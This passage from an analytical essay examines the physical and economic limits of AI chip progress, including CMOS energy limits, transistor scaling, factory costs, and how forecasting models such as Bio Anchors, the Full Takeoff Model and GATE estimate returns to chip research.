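| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

At worst, capacitance will stay at today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007. Thinner wires have less capacitance but more resistance, which slows the signal.

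If each quantity is set to the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Better transistors alone could therefore save only about half the energy.

Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so the limit is about 207 times its efficiency.

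The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so it ranges from roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues describe this as room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold improvement.

The true limit for a working AI chip may be lower, because the calculation covers only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, roughly 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. A chip could get close to the calculated limit only by reusing each number it fetches many times.

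The calculation also excludes some technologies that could exceed its result, including optical links and memory that does its own arithmetic. Another is adiabatic computing, which recovers part of the energy stored in a circuit instead of turning it all into heat.

### How many years are left?

A 207-fold improvement is 7.7 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that rate, the limit would be reached about 21 years after 2023. The next table also uses the fastest and slowest doubling times implied by TSMC's power figures, which were 2.0 years (from its 16nm process to 7nm) and 4.7 years (from N3E to N2P).

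| Limit relative to the H100 | Doubling every 2.0 years | Every 2.7 years | Every 4.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 times | 2034 | 2038 | 2048 |
| 207 times | 2038 | 2044 | 2059 |
| 1,037 times | 2043 | 2050 | 2070 |

On the central estimate, about 18 years of progress at the 2.7-year rate remain after 2026. A later date in the right-hand column means that chips take longer to reach the limit, not that they have further to go. Progress would probably slow as chips approached the limit, so each date is better read as the latest the current rate could last.

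Energy is still a small part of the cost of computation. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues estimate that running one for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity. This is why buyers don't run chips at very low voltages, which would save electricity but slow the chips down. At half the speed, buyers would need twice as many chips to do the same work.

Energy would matter much more if chips became very cheap. If chips were free but no more efficient, the combined cost of hardware and electricity would fall only 11-fold, from $33,000 to $3,000. If their efficiency also rose 207-fold, the total improvement would be about 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that would take 28 years.

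Epoch AI reports a much higher estimate from Cotra (2020), who expected the cost of computation to level off after about a millionfold improvement on 2020. Using shorter numbers would close part of the gap, since going from 16 bits to 4 allows 16 times as many operations per joule. Closing the rest would require much cheaper electricity, a limit near the top of Ho and colleagues' range, or a technology other than CMOS.

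### How small can transistors get?

Epoch AI's model of graphics chips attributes almost all past progress to transistor size and the number of cores, and it assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7nm, roughly the scale of a silicon atom. The median date for reaching that limit is 2030. Designers would then keep adding cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each one. The model predicts that performance will level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second.

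This limit is of little use for judging AI chips, because the model excludes matrix circuits. The H100 already does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The model also leaves out three-dimensional designs.

The date is also doubtful, because the model uses node names as a stand-in for transistor size. TSMC's 2nm process is three nodes from 0.7nm by name (2 × 0.7³ = 0.69). If nodes arrive three years apart, as 3nm and 2nm did, a 0.7nm node would arrive in about 2034.

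Even then, most of the transistor would be far larger than an atom. Ho and colleagues put the spacing between neighbouring gates at 48nm for the 3nm node, and the industry's 2022 roadmap expected it to fall only to 38nm by 2037. If the transistor's other dimension shrank by the same proportion, transistor density would rise by just 60%. Engineers may therefore run out of affordable ways to shrink transistors long before they reach the atomic limit.

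Epoch AI also cites an analysis by the writer Veedrac, who thought in 2021 that density could rise another 20- to 100-fold. Reaching the top of that range depends on stacking layers without much extra wiring or power. At the growth rate since 7nm, 12% a year, a 20-fold increase would take about 26 years and a 100-fold increase about 41 years.

### New transistors and power from below

The most important change already in production is the gate-all-around transistor. It replaces the upright fin with thin horizontal sheets of silicon, and the gate surrounds each sheet. This controls leakage better, so the chip can run at a slightly lower voltage. TSMC adopted the design for its 2nm process, which entered volume production in 2025.

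Gate-all-around transistors address the power slowdown but, like fins, can't get past the limit of 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current.

Engineers are also moving power lines to the back of the wafer. In older chips, power and signals share the layers of wiring above the transistors. Power lines on the back can be thicker, so less voltage is lost on the way to the transistors, and moving them leaves more room for signals on the front. Intel's 18A process, which entered production in 2025, combines backside power with gate-all-around transistors. TSMC is introducing backside power with A16, the process that follows N2P.

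Delivering power from the back of the chip reduces power use and, to a lesser extent, increases density. TSMC claims that N2P uses 36% less power than N3E and that A16 will save another 15% to 20%. Together these savings would make a chip 1.8 to 2.0 times as efficient as one made on N3E, which is about one of the seven or eight doublings that remained after the H100. Some of that gain comes from other process improvements. If the rumoured wafer price is right, A16 will worsen the slowdown in cost reductions.

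Better lithography addresses cost more directly. ASML's newest EUV machines can print details as small as 8nm, which reduces the need for repeated patterning. Yen reports in *EUV lithography* that they became available in 2024, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 2025–2026 as the period for volume manufacturing, though the history of EUV is a good reason not to rely on planned dates. The machines will lower the cost of a transistor only if the savings from fewer exposures exceed their higher price.

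### Stacked transistors and stacked chips

The two transistors in each CMOS pair currently sit side by side. Researchers are trying to build one on top of the other, which could save up to half the area. This would help with the slowdown in density and perhaps in cost, but even if the area halves, transistors get cheaper only if processing a wafer costs less than twice as much. Stacked transistors were still a research technology in 2026, and they make heat harder to remove because more transistors share the same surface.

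Stacking finished chips is much further along. Memory makers had widely adopted it by 2016, when Holt described stacking logic on logic or on memory as an open field. AMD has since put stacked logic into its AI accelerators, starting with the MI300 in 2023.

The main benefit of stacking chips is shorter connections. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, compared with 0.6 for sending it across the chip. Stacking therefore saves power and reduces the time arithmetic circuits spend waiting for data. It does little to lower the cost per transistor, because every layer needs its own silicon and joining the layers costs extra.

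### Candidates beyond CMOS

Only a different kind of switch could remove the limit that stopped voltage from falling. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of needing heat to get over it, so the current can change tenfold with less than 60 millivolts. Researchers had demonstrated this by 2011 in materials other than silicon. Holt reported simulations in which tunnel-transistor circuits were 54% more energy-efficient than CMOS circuits at the same speed, which is less than one doubling of efficiency. Tunnel transistors would also need channels about 5 nm thick with very few defects.

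Spintronic devices store information in the direction of tiny magnets and keep it when the power is off, so they could nearly eliminate leakage. Some types also use very little energy to switch, but in 2016 the most energy-efficient ones were about a hundred times slower than CMOS. That would make them expensive for AI even if each device cost no more than a transistor.

AI chips still used CMOS in 2026. IBM's move to CMOS mainframes gives a sense of how long a rival technology might take to match it. IBM's first CMOS mainframe had a sixth of the capacity of the bipolar machine it was replacing, and CMOS capacity then doubled about once a year until it caught up. At that pace, a device a hundred times slower than CMOS would need nearly seven years to catch up, even if CMOS stopped improving.

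## What AI growth models should infer

AI growth models need a number for r, the return to chip research, and people who cite the slowdowns usually think it should be low. Their argument has four premises:

1. A measure of chip progress slowed down.
2. Research on chips did not.
3. AI progress depends on that measure.
4. The slowdown will last or get worse.

If a slowdown meets all four conditions, models should use a low r, or one that falls over time. None of the slowdowns in power, cost and design clearly meets all four.

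### Did research keep its pace?

Progress in energy efficiency and in cost per transistor clearly slowed. The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for design, because design cost per transistor was only about 30% higher at 2nm than at 28nm.

The second premise does not hold. Companies spend far more on chip research than they did in 2005, but r compares growth rates, and growth in cumulative research fell from 8.5% a year to 5.4% after 2008. With a constant r, that alone would have slowed every measure of progress to 64% of its old pace, enough to explain most of the slowdown in energy efficiency.

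It can't explain why cost per transistor fell so slowly between 28nm and 7nm. At 64% of the old rate of 20% to 30% a year, the cost would still have fallen by 13% to 20% a year, about twice as fast as it did. By this measure, research did achieve less.

Rising design costs don't fit the argument at all, because they measure effort, not progress.

### Which measure does AI depend on?

Cheaper transistors would barely lower the price of an AI chip today. The H100's main die costs about $330 before accounting for defects, and the chip sells for about $26,000, so halving the cost of a transistor would lower the price by 0.6%. If competition cut profits enough to bring the price down to $2,600, the same die would make up 13% of the price, and the cost of its transistors would matter much more.

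An H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, which is more than the die costs but far less than the chip costs. Doubling the chip's efficiency would therefore lower the combined cost of chip and electricity by only about 5%, but it would also let the chip do more work within the limits set by cooling. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates that the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while their power consumption doubled about every 15 years. Nearly all the extra speed therefore had to come from better efficiency.

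These two rates imply that operations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years, roughly as fast as computers in general improved before 2000. Peak ratings overstate how well the chips perform in practice, and part of the gain came from circuits that designers could add only once. AI chips might also have improved even faster if voltage had kept falling. But the power slowdown didn't stop progress on the arithmetic that AI uses.

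Memory is a better argument for a low r. The same paper finds that memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Memory per dollar therefore doubled about once a decade, or somewhat faster if the prices are not adjusted for inflation. Dividing that growth rate by research's 5.4% growth rate gives an r between 1 and 2.

A forecaster who expects AI progress to depend mainly on running models for users could reasonably give this figure some weight, because arithmetic circuits often wait for data from memory during that work. A forecaster interested in training should give it less weight.

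Design costs matter least for the most popular AI chips, because market leaders can spread them over millions of units. These costs may still keep prices high by discouraging competitors.

### Will the slowdowns last?

Voltage can't fall quickly again while chips use ordinary CMOS transistors, and nothing in production has restored the old decline in cost per transistor. Design costs are harder to predict because AI tools may remove much of the work.

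The fourth premise, that the slowdowns will last, is therefore mostly right. A lasting slowdown justifies a lower but constant r. Modeling r as continuing to fall would require evidence that the slowdown will get worse, with each doubling of research achieving less than the last, such as evidence of an approaching physical limit.

### The case for fitting the long record

Optimists point out that computation per dollar kept rising because designers found new sources of improvement when old ones ran out. If designers continue to do so, a model should fit the whole record, which gives an r of about 7. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* makes a related argument from data for 1900 to 2023, treating the long trend as a better guide to the future than recent doubling times of two to three years.

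A plot of price-performance against time isn't enough to estimate r, because it doesn't show how much research produced the progress. Research also grew from a small base, increasing 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Another 18-fold increase, starting from $100 billion a year, would bring spending to $1.8 trillion, or about 1.6% of today's world output.

The long record also includes gains that chipmakers can't repeat. The r of 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 partly reflects falling voltages, and much of the more recent progress came from shorter number formats.

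One-time gains don't explain all of the improvement. Among graphics chips compared at a fixed 16-bit precision, performance per dollar rose 35% a year, and none of that rise came from using shorter numbers. If research grew at 5.4% a year, this gives an r of 5.6. Some of the rise may have come from adding matrix circuits, which is also hard to repeat.

Physical limits are a bigger problem for the optimists, because a high r means research reaches them sooner. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, or 6.6 doublings. With an r of 7.1, cumulative research would need to grow only 1.9-fold to produce those doublings, which would take 12 years at 5.4% a year. Research that productive would soon exhaust the possible gains unless a new technology was ready, and no rival to CMOS is close to replacing it in AI chips.

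### Counting the slowdowns twice

Both arguments put too little weight on which years each estimate of r covers. After 2005, chips' operating voltages barely fell. From about 2012, the cost per transistor also fell more slowly, and chips cost more to design. The chips' prices and performance already reflect any harm this did to computation per dollar, so an r fitted to those years measures the return to chip research with the slowdowns included.

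The estimate of r fell by about 40%, from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the decade after. If a forecaster cuts 4.3 by another 40% because Dennard scaling has ended and transistors have stopped getting cheaper, r falls to 2.6. With cumulative research growing 5.4% a year, computation per dollar should then double about every five years. But in the published series for AI and graphics chips, it doubled every 1.7 to 3.0 years.

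An engineer's chart of supply voltages describes one of the causes of an economist's estimate of r, so the two are not independent reasons for pessimism. They are easy to mistake for independent reasons because they come from different fields.

A further deduction is still reasonable in some cases, most clearly when r was fitted to years before the mid-2000s, because that estimate includes gains from falling voltage that later chips didn't get.

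A deduction also makes sense if the data include one-time gains. For example, computation per dollar might double four times in a decade, with one doubling coming from a switch to shorter numbers. If numbers can't get any shorter, only three doublings are repeatable, and an r of 5.2 falls to 3.9. This correction is too large for a series that measures every chip at the same precision.

A slowdown may also have begun after the data end. The period from 2008 to 2018 misses the stall in transistor prices after 7nm and the drop in density growth from 25% to 12% a year. Using newer price data is a better way to correct for this than guessing, and so far those data suggest the opposite of a slowdown, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Part of that rise came from Nvidia charging less per die, so some caution is sensible, but the newer data don't support a large deduction.

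Physical limits ahead are the best reason to lower r, because past data can't fully reflect a limit that chips have yet to approach. A forecaster should also use a lower r if AI will supply more thinking but no more laboratories, and that would be true even if Dennard scaling had never ended.

### How the models treat chip progress

The main models all measure chip progress by computation per dollar, but they handle the slowdowns differently.

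| Model | Data behind it | Trend or return | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Computer prices, including 1970–2018 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the level assumed for 2025 |
| Full Takeoff Model | Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | r = 5.2 | r falls towards zero near physical limits |
| *GATE* | The same 5.2 | r = 1.8 after an adjustment | 100,000 times the starting level |
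| Davidson and colleagues | Historical estimates | r of about 5 | About 100 times in the current paradigm, a million times in total |

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors extends a price trend and does not include r. In the price series it uses, computation per dollar doubled every 1.1 years from 1970 to 2008 and every 3.0 years from 2008 to 2018. Cotra forecasts a doubling every 2.5 years, which is much closer to the later rate, so her forecast already includes most of the slowdown.

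The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole Bio Anchors framework amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the forecasts of computation per dollar from Cotra and the Full Takeoff Model have both been fairly accurate so far. The large error was in software, where both forecast that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year and the actual figure was about 200%. A moderate error in r would have mattered much less over those years.

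Other forecasters expected slower progress in chips. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 4.1 years. This doesn't have to mean steeply diminishing returns, because if cumulative research grows only 4% a year, that doubling time corresponds to an r of 4.2.

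Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model replaces the price trend with research spending and an r of 5.2, which he fitted to Epoch AI's data on graphics chips.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected growth in cumulative research to fall gradually towards 4% a year until investors recognised how valuable AI could be. At 4%, computation per dollar would have grown about 21% a year, in continuous terms. Epoch AI measured 40% a year for 2023 to 2025. Three years of data are too few to refute the model, particularly if research budgets rose faster than he assumed, but they don't suggest that his r was too high.

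Davidson gives three answers to the objection that chips are approaching physical limits:

- The fitted r already makes each doubling harder than the last.
- The model lowers r further as computation per dollar rises.
- A new kind of hardware might improve faster than the current one.

Davidson's first answer is weak on its own. With a constant r of 5.2, each doubling takes only about 14% more research than the one before, whereas rapid voltage reduction ended within a few years. Lowering r near the limit handles this better, but the result depends on where the limit is, and Davidson writes that a detailed investigation was beyond the scope of his report. New hardware is a real possibility, but modelers shouldn't count on it. He accepts in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that hardware progress might become much more difficult near the limits of the current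 paradigm.

**GATE.** Epoch AI's model has an explicit ceiling. It multiplies the growth that research would otherwise produce by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured on a logarithmic scale:

growth = growth without a ceiling × log(ceiling / current level) / log(ceiling / starting level)

By default, *GATE* starts at 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar and has a ceiling of 10²³, which leaves room for five tenfold improvements. After a hundredfold improvement, three of the five remain, so growth is 60% of what it would be without a ceiling. The modellers consider ceilings from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ plausible, and the 60% becomes 33% with the lowest of these ceilings and 71% with the highest.

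The ceiling is based on the energy limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for 4-bit operations, and on the assumptions that electricity will become ten times cheaper and chips will last ten years. The starting level, however, is based on the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Using 16-bit operations for both would lower the ceiling to about 10²², a 10,000-fold improvement instead of a 100,000-fold one.

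*GATE* also seems to reduce r, which equals λ/β, implicitly. The modellers set β to 0.4/5.2, or 0.077, so that a λ of 0.4 would reproduce Davidson's estimate. They later lowered λ to 0.14 to allow for extra money buying less than a proportional amount of labour, but left β unchanged, so r fell from 5.2 to 0.14/0.077, or 1.8.

Davidson measured progress against dollars spent, so his estimate of 5.2 for r would already reflect any increase in spending that went into higher wages. Lowering λ may still be right for a sudden surge in spending, when companies compete for the same few engineers. But β should then fall in proportion, to about 0.027, so that r remains 5.2.

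The difference takes a long time to appear, because *GATE* sets initial growth in computation per dollar at 27.5% a year whatever the value of r. If research spending grows 5.4% a year and the ceiling is far away, growth under the lower r falls only to about 24% after ten years. It eventually settles at about 10%, compared with 28% for an r of 5.2.

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, consider what would happen if AI did all the thinking in chip research. They estimate about a 65% chance that the resulting feedback loop alone would keep accelerating, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Even a strong loop would have delays, since factories need months to adopt a new technology and many more to produce a stock of chips.

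If thinking and equipment contribute equally to research, an overall r of 5 means an r of 2.5 for thinking, which is above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. An overall r of 1.8 means only 0.9 for thinking, which is below it. Adjusting Davidson's estimate for wages a second time could therefore reverse the conclusion.

If current technology has room for only a hundredfold improvement, an accelerating loop would get fewer than seven doublings before reaching the limit. The millionfold figure assumes that chips could approach the Landauer limit, which would take technology well beyond today's CMOS.

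AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* uses the newer AI Futures Model to adjust an earlier forecast of AI progress. The forecasters expect growth in training computation and in the human workforce to slow. Training computation depends on budgets as well as chips, so its growth could slow even if r stays at 5.

### Can factory costs outgrow the economy?

Another objection is that chip factories keep getting more expensive. The price of a leading factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern called Rock's law. TSMC's Fab 18, which started operating in 2020, cost about $17 billion, when annual world output was about $85 trillion. If Rock's law continues and world output doubles every 25 years, a single new factory would cost a full year of world output by about 2080. Progress that depends on ever more expensive factories must therefore slow well before then.

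The price of one factory is the wrong measure for the present, although the arithmetic is right. If a factory costs twice as much and its chips provide three times as much computation, the factory cost of each operation falls by a third. Chip prices have to cover the cost of factories, so an r based on those prices already includes the rise in factory costs so far. Deducting that rise again would be another case of double counting.

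Larger factories can't offset higher costs forever, because the number of factories can't fall below one. Building a smaller factory doesn't solve the problem, since extreme-ultraviolet machines don't come in half-size versions at half the price. A factory with half the budget would produce much less than half as many chips.

This limit is probably a few decades away. Suppose a leading factory costs $25 billion today and the world is willing to spend 1% of its output, about $1.1 trillion, on one new factory a year. With the same growth rates, the factory's price would reach that budget in about 26 years. If computation per dollar doubled every 2.5 years until then, it would rise about 1,350-fold. That is not far below the 2,300-fold improvement we would get if chips were free and ran at the central estimate of the energy limit, so factory costs and physics may become serious constraints around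 the same time.

The size of the economy also limits research budgets, and models should represent this as a cap on research spending, without changing r. Open Philanthropy's summary of the Full Takeoff Model caps spending on chip research at 1% of world output, while the *Takeoff speeds report* gives 3%. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, perhaps 3% a year, and cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate. With an r of 5.2, computation per dollar would then double every 4.4 years, compared with every 2.5 years if research kept growing at its recent rate.

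Research budgets could stop growing much sooner if AI companies stopped increasing their chip purchases, since chipmakers pay for research out of their sales. Progress would slow gradually. If research spending stayed at $100 billion a year for a decade, growth in cumulative research would fall from 5.4% to about 3.5% a year. With an r of 5.2, computation per dollar would then still double every 3.8 years.

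*GATE* treats factories separately from research. In its model, the cost of adding computing capacity rises steeply with the speed of expansion, because new factories take years to build and suppliers need time to expand. Growth in the number of chips therefore slows even if research remains as productive as before.

### What a given r implies

If cumulative research grows 10% a year, it doubles every 7.3 years, and computation per dollar doubles every 7.3/r years. The table compares this case with the recent growth rate of 5.4%, at which cumulative research doubles every 12.8 years.

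| r | Doubling time at recent research growth | Doubling time at 10% research growth | Improvement in ten years at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year | 870 times |
| 5.2 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years | 140 times |
| 4.3 | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 60 times |
| 1 | 12.8 years | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |

Growth of 10% a year in cumulative chip research is a demanding assumption. If companies have spent about $1.9 trillion so far, they would have to spend about $190 billion in the first year, nearly twice *GATE*'s estimate for 2022. In Davidson's forecast, cumulative research would take about eight years to reach 10% growth even if annual spending began to grow 17% a year.

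Using an r of 4.3 instead of 5.2 changes the doubling time by only a few months. But an r of 1 is hard to reconcile with what has happened. At the recent growth rate of research, it would mean that computation per dollar doubles every 12.8 years, more than four times the doubling time in the slowest published series for AI and graphics chips.

With the higher values of r, by contrast, improvement soon approaches its ceiling. At an r of 5.2, ten years of 10% growth would produce a 140-fold improvement, more than the hundredfold that Davidson and colleagues expect from the current paradigm. Applying *GATE*'s ceiling formula to that growth rate reduces the improvement to about 56-fold with the default ceiling, and to about 21-fold if the ceiling is only a hundred times today's level.
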